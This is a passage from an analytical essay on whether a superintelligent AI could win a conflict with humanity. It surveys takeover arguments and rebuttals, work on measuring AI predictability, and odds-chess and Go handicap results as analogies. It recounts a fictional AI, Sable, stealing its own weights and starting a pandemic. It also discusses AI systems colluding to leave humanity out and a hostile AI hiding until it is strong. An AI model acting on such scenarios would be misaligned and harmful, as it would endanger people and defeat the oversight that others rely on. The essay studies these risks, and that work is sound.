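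The closer people already are to the limits, the less such an opponent could outperform them. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that the limits are real but sees no reason to think people have reached them. He cites Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which participants answered questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union until a given date. Tetlock scored forecasts by their squared error, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After one year the best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25, against 0.37 for the others. The superforecasters' forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than the others' forecasts 100 days ahead.

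The advantage of expertise can disappear over longer periods. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Sotala also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who group warfare with poker because in both, good moves reliably improve the odds even though nobody can be sure of the result. If they are right, a superior strategist could have an advantage in a war without being able to foresee how it would go.

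### Knowledge that has to come from experiments

Lee's argument about experiments starts from a point Yudkowsky and Soares make themselves. They describe AI models as "grown, not crafted", because engineers run a training process without understanding what it produces. They compare training to evolution, which gave peacocks their long tails. If evolution ran again from very similar conditions, they write, the result would be wildly different, and "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are."

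Lee agrees with them and asks why the same would not be true for an AI. The book's "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design living things for its own purposes. But organisms are also grown. If some grown systems are too complex for anyone to predict, then an AI that designed one would have to make it, see what went wrong and try again. Lee thinks the same is true of battles and elections. Cleverer people think of better experiments, but the results still regularly surprise them, and the experiments take time and money.

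*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares how AI learned chess and driving. AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle, in which better driving brought more realistic data and the data brought better driving. Each round had to happen on real roads, and safety limited how much larger it could be than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever new knowledge requires trials on people or organisations. An AI preparing an attack would not ask for permission, but it would have to hide its trials, which would also limit their size.

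Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of their supplement, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of it on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only two and a half times as fast. Likewise, minds that thought a thousand times faster than people would not produce technology a thousand times faster.

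They argue, however, that a very fast thinker would put most of its effort into shortening the wait for experimental results. It could get more out of old data, replace a slow test with many quick ones, or run several experiments at once and untangle the results afterwards. It could also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. The engineers of the first GPS satellites did something like this when they included one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

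They also use Einstein as an example of how much a good thinker can learn from existing data. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, before astronomers tested it on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919. They cite the Human Genome Project as an example of the effect of better methods. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years.

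These examples show that thinking can replace some experiments, but not that it can replace most of them in biology. General relativity has simple laws that apply everywhere, so a few old measurements could test it severely, whereas an organism is the product of many accidents of evolution. The Human Genome Project still took 13 years, and it only read existing DNA, without designing new life. Building for the ten best guesses helps only if one of them is correct.

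A participant in the LessWrong discussion of pinball notes that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but then need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. He takes the two days as a sign of how far thought alone can go. Another doubts that a machine could get from there to a weapon that killed everyone without a lot of laboratory work. Kraus thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares's methods could bring very large speed-ups, but that it might still be hard to invent microscopic self-replicating factories, especially for a system only moderately smarter than people.

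### Unequal resources

Even a small difference in skill can decide a chess game when both players have the same pieces. But an AI that wanted to take over would start with almost nothing, against governments and companies that own the factories, weapons and power stations and would not want to give them up. Another LessWrong commenter observes that in Go, even an infinitely intelligent player would lose to an average one who had enough extra stones.

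Lee gives examples from the Second World War, when Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped to build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped to break German codes. Their discoveries mattered enormously, but none of them gained much political power. Using their ideas required governments to enrich uranium and intercept messages on a huge scale, so Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge of people whom Lee considers cleverer than them.

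In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that if fast information-processing were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, or about 3 standard deviations above average. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which men who headed the largest companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Doctors scored about 1.2 and economists about 1, although the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors.

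AI Impacts has another explanation for the Swedish figures. If leaders also need something like charisma, and more charismatic people tend to have slightly lower scores, the data would look the same even if intelligence were very useful to a leader. The scores also cover a narrow range, so a gap of half a standard deviation between doctors and mayors reveals little about a mind far outside the human range. The wartime examples are poor evidence about what happens when the cleverer party wants power for itself, because the scientists wanted the same victory as the leaders they worked for.

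A more practical reply is that an AI doesn't have to start the conflict with few resources. It could earn money, as Karnofsky's copies do, or receive it, as the chatbot @Truth_Terminal did. Most importantly, people may give it resources because it is useful. One participant in the LessWrong discussion accepts the argument about extra Go stones but replies that people who aren't worried about AI "are actively trying to give the AIs as many stones as they can."

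This makes the size of humanity's head start partly a matter of choice. In Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus reads the story as a list of points where people could have stopped Sable. Companies could guard weights better, and laboratories could screen their customers. Developers could also use small, cheap models to check an AI's memory, emails and other output for signs of a plot. People could take all these measures without being cleverer than Sable, but they would have to act before they knew there was a threat.

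### AI systems on humanity's side

Lee notes that a person can easily avoid losing badly to a chess program by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends, which gives the person about an even chance. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and rival companies to match it within months. He also expects developers to be able to copy leading models and give the copies different goals. He therefore thinks the relevant comparison is between the best AI and "humans advised by the second-best AI".

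Barak and Edelman reach a similar conclusion by dividing AI systems according to their goals. A system with short-term goals produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or software. A system with long-term goals pursues a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has played out, such as raising a company's value over ten years. A takeover would need a system with long-term goals, and such systems would have to be much more powerful than those with short-term goals. Otherwise, people could use the short-term systems to defend themselves.

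They doubt that long-term systems would have such an advantage. The further ahead anyone plans, the more chance matters, until a sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. They imagine a company with AI engineers and a human chief executive competing against a company run entirely by AI. They expect AI to be a far better engineer than any unaided human but at most a slightly better chief executive. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, so a human executive could use ideas she could not have thought of.

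Barak and Edelman add that long-term strategy is hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. If every step carries a 1% chance of a dead end, about 37% of attempts at a 100-step task reach the reward, but only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task do. This difficulty is real, but they were writing when GPT-3 was a leading language model and reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games. Developers now routinely use it to train language models. Kraus also notes that businesses want agents that act more independently because they expect them to be profitable, so buyers may not be content with short-term systems.

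AI Impacts, which is sympathetic to arguments from chaos, thinks Barak and Edelman go too far. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic situations. In its view, their argument suggests that the gap between a superintelligence and people with AI assistance is smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that people would not know how to steer the defending systems either. According to Kraus, they expect that AI systems might cooperate and leave humanity out. Kraus answers that steering may be easier than they believe and would not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. There could be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appeared, and a plot would need a great many of them to join or keep quiet.

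Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a person and a chess program used to beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. If war went the same way, people would be following advice they couldn't judge, and their safety would depend on whether the AI advising them was loyal. In Lee's own example, a loyal copy gives the defenders only an even chance, and they would also need the head start in resources to do much better.

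### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the word "superintelligence". They think the important quantity is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so they see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people using AI.

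Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI abilities to keep growing, but they also expect people to be able to keep very capable systems from gaining dangerous power. The methods would be familiar from other engineering, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, or shutting it down automatically when it crosses a set limit. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about people's ability to limit a system's power, which is why they care so much about its goals. However, Narayanan and Kapoor say their analysis leaves out military AI, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply it to a war.

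People lose to machines at chess largely because humans calculate slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real-world tasks depend so much on speed, and that in many others people are already close to the limit set by chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

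A critic argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that both predictions are already false or soon will be. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test fairly. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss an experiment in which a model tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. By that standard, an AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would not refute the prediction. In a proper test, the AI would have to try to persuade people to do themselves real harm, which no ethics board would approve. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit they have not settled how much to allow for well-known human weaknesses, such as impatience.

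Narayanan and Kapoor's later statements keep the thesis but clarify its conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan still expects AI's effects to take decades because of the many bottlenecks between ability and impact. But in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about that kind of discontinuity, so the two sides are partly describing different futures.

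### Where the two camps differ

Both camps accept that a superintelligence would not know everything and that experiments take time and resources. They disagree about how many useful patterns in biology, war and human behaviour remain undiscovered, which nobody has measured. Lee expects few that would give anyone full control. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that there is no principled reason to expect so few, and that any argument for that view must also allow for the large advances people still expect to make themselves.

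They also disagree about how far ahead the first dangerous system would be. Lee's even match between AI systems requires that it lead the others by months at most. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems too strong to stop. Kraus finds their reasons unclear and suspects they have in mind the jump from chimpanzees to humans. If there is no such break, people could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer, and would have AI allies nearly as strong as the dangerous system.

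Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. Kraus finds this implausible because job losses, scams and smaller disasters would probably have alarmed the public long before then. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks."

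Finally, the camps differ in whether they consider many strategies or one. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI needs to find only one strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that every strategy fails. Kraus examines a single strategy and finds a series of obstacles. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole plan works about 35% of the time. But if an AI has ten separate plans, each with only a 10% chance of success, at least one of them works about 65% of the time. The second calculation assumes that a failed attempt doesn't alert people, who might then prevent the remaining attempts.

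## The case that predictability can be measured and designed for

Both camps are arguing about a conflict that has not happened, so neither can check its forecasts against results. In 2023, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and others launched Predictable AI, a research programme on forecasts that people can check, with the paper *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*. They aim to predict whether a system's result will be good enough for the user, rather than everything the system does.

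A *validity indicator* is a measurable result of using a system, such as whether an answer was correct, whether an action was safe or how long a job took. Predicting a validity indicator is different from predicting the system's behaviour. If a program labels every medical scan "healthy", anyone can predict its next answer. But predicting when that answer will be wrong requires working out which patients are ill, which is the problem the program was supposed to solve.

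Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and their colleagues recommend that people choosing between two equally good systems pick the one whose failures they can foresee. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) give the example of two driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other does better overall, but its misses are random. They still consider the first safer because a person would know to take over at dusk, but not when to take over from the second.

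### The unpredictability score

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability, Q, as the lowest average error that any predictor within a given budget can reach:

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | H), v ) ]

V is the validity indicator, and H is all the information the predictor may use beforehand, such as the task, the system, the user and earlier results. The predictor p̂ uses H to assign a probability to each possible value of V, and v is the actual result when someone uses the system. The function S scores the probabilities against that result, with lower scores for better forecasts. E averages the score over all the cases that come up in use. F is the set of predictors that someone could build within given limits on computing power, data, memory or time, and "min" is the lowest average score among them. The full definition also fixes how far ahead the forecast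 must reach, which could be one answer or several months.

S has to be a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. The Brier score is one. If she gives a success the probability q, her score is (q − 1)² when it happens and q² when it doesn't. If the true probability is p, her expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

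The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misjudging the probability, and it is zero when q = p. The term p(1 − p) stays the same whatever the forecast. A score based on the absolute difference between forecast and result would not be proper. If the true probability were 62.5%, an honest forecaster would have an expected error of 0.469, but one who exaggerated to 100% would have an expected error of only 0.375.

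The programme's main illustration is a set of six self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%, whose failures depend in different ways on how winding and how foggy the road is. In a simplified version, each trip either succeeds or fails. If one car's failures look random, the best forecast is a 62.5% chance of success for every trip, which has a Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. If another car fails on every winding road and on no straight one, a forecast based only on whether the road is winding is always right and scores 0. Passengers can avoid the second car's failures by taking the train when the road is winding, even though both cars have the same success rate.

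A third car shows why the definition includes a budget. Suppose half of all trips are on winding roads, three-quarters are in fog, the two are independent, and the car fails only when both occur. It again fails on 37.5% of trips. A predictor given only the shape of the road can be certain of success on straight roads, but on winding ones its best prediction is a 25% chance of success. Its average score is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.094. A predictor also given the fog conditions scores 0, so the car's unpredictability falls to zero even though the car hasn't changed.

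The choice of predictors can also matter in law, because liability for damage often depends on whether someone could have foreseen it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes judging foreseeability by what any available and diligent method would have predicted, rather than by what the designers expected.

Some error may remain no matter how good the predictor is. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. This remaining error reflects *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance, rather than *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. If a system and its surroundings involved no chance, a predictor with complete information and unlimited resources could bring the score to 0.

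In practice it is hard to tell chance from ignorance. The first car's failures might come from a sensor that sticks in cold weather, which nobody has thought to record. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that seemingly random errors can follow a pattern. Researchers also can't try every predictor within a budget, so they report the score of the best one they tried, and the true minimum may be lower.

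Brier scores can also be misleading when two systems succeed at different rates. A car that fails at random on 5% of trips has a score of 0.0475, about half that of the third car with the weaker predictor, even though nobody can predict when it will fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also use a rescaled Brier score, called Winkler's score, which is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that always states the system's average success rate.

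### The validity envelope

A system that often fails can still be useful if people know where it works. Its *validity envelope* is the set of conditions under which they can predict that it will do well. Formally, it is the largest part of the range of cases in which average validity is at least ω and the predictor's average error is at most σ. The user chooses both limits.

For passengers who accept only trips that are certain to succeed, the envelope of the car that fails on winding roads is all straight roads, or 62.5% of trips. The randomly failing car has no envelope for them. The third car's envelope is the 50% of trips on straight roads if they know only the shape of the road, and 62.5% of trips if they also know about the fog. But both limits in the definition are averages, so an envelope with 99% success could include a rare kind of trip that always fails.

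Pacchiardi and colleagues measured something similar for language models. An outside predictor estimates the probability that the model will answer each question correctly, and the user rejects questions whose probability is below some threshold. Raising the threshold leaves fewer questions but usually lowers the error rate among them. The "predictably valid region" is the share of questions that remains once the error rate falls below a chosen tolerance.

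The study paired 41 language models with 12 simple predictors that used the text of exam-style questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Most of the predictors did little better than chance. The best pairs kept a useful share of the questions when the user tolerated 20% errors, but that share fell sharply at 10% and was close to zero below 5%. Results were worse on a second benchmark that the predictors had not seen in training. The best model answered only 75% of the questions correctly, and newer models would leave fewer errors to filter out. But a user who needed an error rate of one in a thousand could have relied on these pairs for almost none of the questions.

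An envelope can also go out of date. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply to AI the methods engineers use for other machines. They hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The evidence is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. If a company changes the model, the instructions or a connected tool, it has to test the affected parts again.

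### Calibration, discrimination and consistency

An agent predicts its own validity when it says how sure it is that it has done a task correctly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the quality of these predictions in three ways.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual success rate. To measure it, the researchers group tasks by the agent's confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. In their example, a software team automatically blocks any code change that a reviewing agent is more than 85% sure contains a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure, the team will block many good changes.

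*Discrimination* is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the fraction of all possible success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The third measure is the Brier score, which depends on both. An example with two code-review agents shows how the three differ. Both agents judge 70% of submissions correctly. Agent A always gives a confidence of 70%. Agent B gives 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong.

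| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average calibration gap (lower is better) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.029 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a team decide which reviews to check. Agent B is slightly miscalibrated, yet a team could accept its confident reviews and send the rest to a person. Rabanser and colleagues report 1 minus the calibration gap and 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better on all their measures.

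*Consistency* is how similarly a system behaves each time it repeats a task. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of results by running a task several times, finding the share p of runs that succeed, and computing (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. A task passed in 80% of runs scores 0.36. An airline's AI agent that grants the same refund request in three attempts and refuses it in two would score 0.04.

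This measure is closely related to the Brier score, because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). As in the forecaster's formula, p(1 − p) is the lowest expected Brier score for someone who knows how often the agent passes the task but nothing about the particular run. A consistency of 0.36 therefore means that this person can't expect a Brier score below 0.16. Measured consistency tends to be too high when there are few runs. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times, so an agent that passed or failed by the toss of a fair coin would have a measured consistency of 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0.

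Rabanser and colleagues agree that predictability would need no separate attention in an agent that never failed, since it would also be consistent and could safely be certain. But they say current agents are far from perfect, and that their accuracy has improved faster than their reliability. If two agents each pass 60% of tasks, one may always fail the same 40% while the other fails different tasks each time. Engineers can study the first agent's failures and avoid giving it those tasks.

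### Who makes the prediction

The predictor can be a person, the system itself or an outside model. People have done poorly so far. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that in a challenge set by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, people barely beat random guessing at predicting which tasks GPT-4 would get right. The errors did have a pattern. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports that people's sense of how hard a question is predicts language models' performance well, but that people make little use of it when deciding which answers to distrust.

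A system's own confidence can predict its success better than an outside predictor can, although some agents are badly overconfident. In an experiment on data wrangling, which means putting messy data into a standard format, the largest GPT-3 model's confidence had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.125 for an outside predictor (lower is better). But a system usually has to do the task before it can report its confidence, which costs money and may be too late if the task is dangerous. Training on human preferences, which developers use to make models more helpful, can also worsen their calibration.

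The outside predictor in that experiment was a small model trained on earlier successes and failures. It made each prediction before GPT-3 was given the task. When the researchers rejected every task it gave less than a 1% chance of success, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The success rate on the remaining tasks rose from 55.2% to 69.2%.

An outside predictor's accuracy depends heavily on the information it uses. In a competition for AI agents that navigate a simulated arena, always forecasting the most common result with certainty had a Brier score of 0.453 (lower is better). Using the overall success rate as the forecast scored 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate scored 0.176. Adding three facts about the task, including the size of the reward and its distance, lowered the score to 0.154.

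In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) looked for features that would work for almost any question. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding of other people's beliefs. A language model then rated 16,108 questions on each scale. For instance, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may be at level 4 for understanding other people's beliefs but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

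A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. If a question demands much more than that on any scale, the system will probably fail, and the scale shows why. The researchers trained a predictor for each of 15 language models on these ratings and a measure of how easy each question was to guess. The average AUROC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Predicting a model's average accuracy for every question gives 0.5, because every question gets the same prediction.

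A predictor that used a numerical summary of each question's wording did nearly as well on familiar tasks, at 0.81, but fell to 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing. How predictable the same models looked therefore depended on how researchers described the questions. The predictor based on the 18 scales also lost accuracy on new benchmarks, mostly for models trained to reason step by step. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in their data, including a shortage of very hard questions, but they have not shown that adding harder questions would fix it.

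In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried (2026) predict coding agents' success on new tasks from features such as the problem statement and the existing code. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give this method's AUROC as 0.84 but show how such a figure can be misleading. In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 runs, but its AUROC within each task is 0.5 because it gives every run of that task the same chance of success.

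They found the same problem in much larger collections of runs. Monitors that watched the early part of an agent's work scored only 0.50 to 0.55 at telling successful runs from failed runs of the same task, though they improved later in the run. People can therefore predict which tasks an agent is likely to fail much better than they can tell, early on, that a particular attempt is going wrong. Those predictions are good enough for deciding which tasks to give to a person, but not for deciding when to interrupt the agent.

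### Building systems that fail where people expect

Predictions improved in these experiments because the predictors improved, but developers could also try to make the systems themselves more predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes one proposal, which is to penalise a model more heavily during training for errors on easy questions than on hard ones, so that it fails where people expect it to. Another proposal is to train models to decline tasks that are beyond them. There is also early evidence that neural networks become simpler when they learn to predict their own internal states as a side task, which may make them more predictable.

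These changes might reduce performance. In the simulated arena, an agent called Sparklemotion succeeded more often than one called Juohmaru but was much less predictable. The programme has no general rule for choosing between two such systems, and there probably isn't one, because the choice depends on how harmful a failure is compared with a task left undone. Rabanser and colleagues add that it depends on whether anyone checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may make a useful assistant but could be unacceptable if it works alone. High consistency would be a fault in a brainstorming tool.

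### Predictable does not mean safe

A system that always succeeds or always fails has an unpredictability score of 0, because predicting that outcome every time is never wrong. A system that always fails also has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. Pacchiardi and colleagues combine predictability with accuracy because ranking by predictability alone would put a model that always fails at the top.

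An agent can be predictable and still cause harm, for example by reliably transferring its employer's money to a stranger. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users do not share. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still get a high average.

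The claim that humanity would certainly lose to a superintelligence is also a claim that the outcome is predictable. Suppose the validity indicator is whether people survive the conflict. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people never survive, so a forecast of certain defeat has a Brier score of 0. If the true chance of defeat were instead 90%, a forecast of 90% would have an expected score of 0.09.

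But nobody can measure this score as they can for a car, because there have been no conflicts with a superintelligence to average over. A forecast has to draw on other contests in which one side was far more skilled.

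## What contests between unequal players show

Chess is a good place to look for such contests, because players have numerical ratings from which anyone can calculate how lopsided a game should be. An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a player rated 700 points below his opponent, the exponent is 700/400, or 1.75. Since 10^1.75 is about 56, he can expect to score 1/(1 + 56), or about 1.7%, of the points.

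The formula also works in reverse. Someone who takes a share s of the points from opponents with an average rating R has a *performance rating* of R + 400 log₁₀(s / (1 − s)). Performance ratings can be used to measure a handicap. In chess, the stronger player can "give odds" by starting without some pieces. If a program plays without a rook, its performance rating is roughly the rating a person needs to score evenly against it.

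### Giving odds at chess

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used handicap games to test the claim that an amateur can't expect to beat a far superior opponent. titotal is rated about 1100 and the chess engine Stockfish 14 about 3549, so the Elo formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million in an even game. The real chance is probably lower, because the formula is crude for gaps this large.

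When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won two games and lost two. When it played without a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to beat it once. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

titotal's method was to swap pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and a set without the queen 30, so titotal began with 30% more. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, the count would be 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left for setting traps. An extra rook is harder to use because it stays in the corner for much of the game, so the two sides fight the opening with practically equal forces.

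titotal concludes that some imbalances in resources are too large for any intelligence to overcome. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reaches a similar conclusion by arithmetic. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. Taking away the queen, which it counts as roughly ten pawns, should therefore reduce AlphaZero to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush" it. By the Elo formula, he would take 99.7% of the points.

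This estimate can be checked against results from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on a neural network. Volunteers have trained versions of the network specifically for games in which it starts with missing pieces. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these "odds bots" on his home computers, has published many of their results.

In blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game, the estimate was badly wrong. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a player has to be nearly an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even with the bot that plays without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2500 could still expect to win a match, but with a score far below 99.7%.

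Some grandmasters lose to a chess engine even when it starts without its queen. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, gives Nikita Petrov's record at these odds as 21 wins, 15 draws and 79 losses, or 25% of the points. He may have played mostly very fast games. In the same thread, Kaufman (2025) reports that players with three minutes plus two seconds a move broke even at a rating of 2767 on the website Lichess. Petrov's rating there was higher, at 2900.

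Smaller handicaps gave these results:

| Leela plays without | Human player | Time for the human | Human's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 min + 1 s a move | 59% of 34 games |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 25% of 59 games |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | 3 min + 2 s | 32% of 14 games |
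| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 29% of 31 games |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 12.5% of 16 games |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 min + 10 s | 17% of 18 games |

Nakamura's results are from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and Lenderman's are from Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games at queen-for-knight odds. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at Xiong's time limit, and only Xiong came out ahead over 30 games.

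The estimate looks much better in slow chess. The 17 players in the table played at a club in Jerusalem and had 90 minutes each, while Leela answered at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, a performance rating of 2321. In blitz against the top grandmasters, its rating was 2909 with the same handicap. Giving the humans more time therefore lowered Leela's performance rating by about 600 points, although the two groups of players were very different.

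Based on these games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated 2400 would break even in slow chess at rook odds, and one rated 2600 at knight odds. The older rule gives a similar figure for rook odds, since a rook is worth five pawns and losing it, at 200 points per pawn, would reduce AlphaZero to 2500. Kaufman's project estimates that a missing queen is about twice as big a handicap as a missing rook, so a grandmaster with 90 minutes should beat Leela comfortably at queen odds. None of these matches tested that directly.

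Time matters so much because people with a winning position usually lose it through a few errors. Lichess scores players' accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's choices. In Jerusalem, nobody with an accuracy below 97% beat Leela at rook odds, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Leela keeps the position complicated until the human overlooks something. In the queen-for-knight games, people needed more than 70 moves on average to win.

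Stockfish doesn't play this way, which is part of the reason titotal beat it so easily. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds, since a person can deliberately choose positions that an amateur will find difficult. The Leela volunteers have in effect trained a program to do that. titotal mentions a grandmaster who won 80% of his games at knight odds against an older program, Komodo, whereas Lenderman took only 17% of the points from Leela. The head start a strong human needs thus grew when programmers began to work on winning from behind, and an AI that had to fight from a weak position would have good reason to work on this too.

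Odds chess resembles a real conflict between people and an advanced AI in that one side has more skill and the other has more resources. In chess, though, both players see the whole board and the rules never change. titotal could also lose dozens of games and keep playing until winning one. titotal expects secrets, betrayal and new technology to favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. But people might have a much larger advantage than an extra queen if they discovered a hostile AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers.

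One reader objects that discovering a hostile AI early is itself a contest of intelligence, since the AI wouldn't reveal itself when it is weakest. The same reader points to strategy video games, where the hardest settings often give the computer vast extra resources and experienced players still beat it.

An advantage in resources also helps only those who know how to use it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake anyway. When titotal was a child, titotal's father used to win without his queen. The comparison with humanity therefore depends on whether people facing a superintelligence would be more like the adult titotal or the child. They might resemble the adult in a war fought with familiar weapons, but if the conflict depended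 on science they didn't have, they would be closer to the child, and their factories and armies would be worth much less.

### Two stones at Go

In Go, the weaker player can take a handicap by placing extra stones on the board before the game. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, the strongest Go program, and won two of three games. He had put his chance of beating it at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026). The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought six stones might be necessary.

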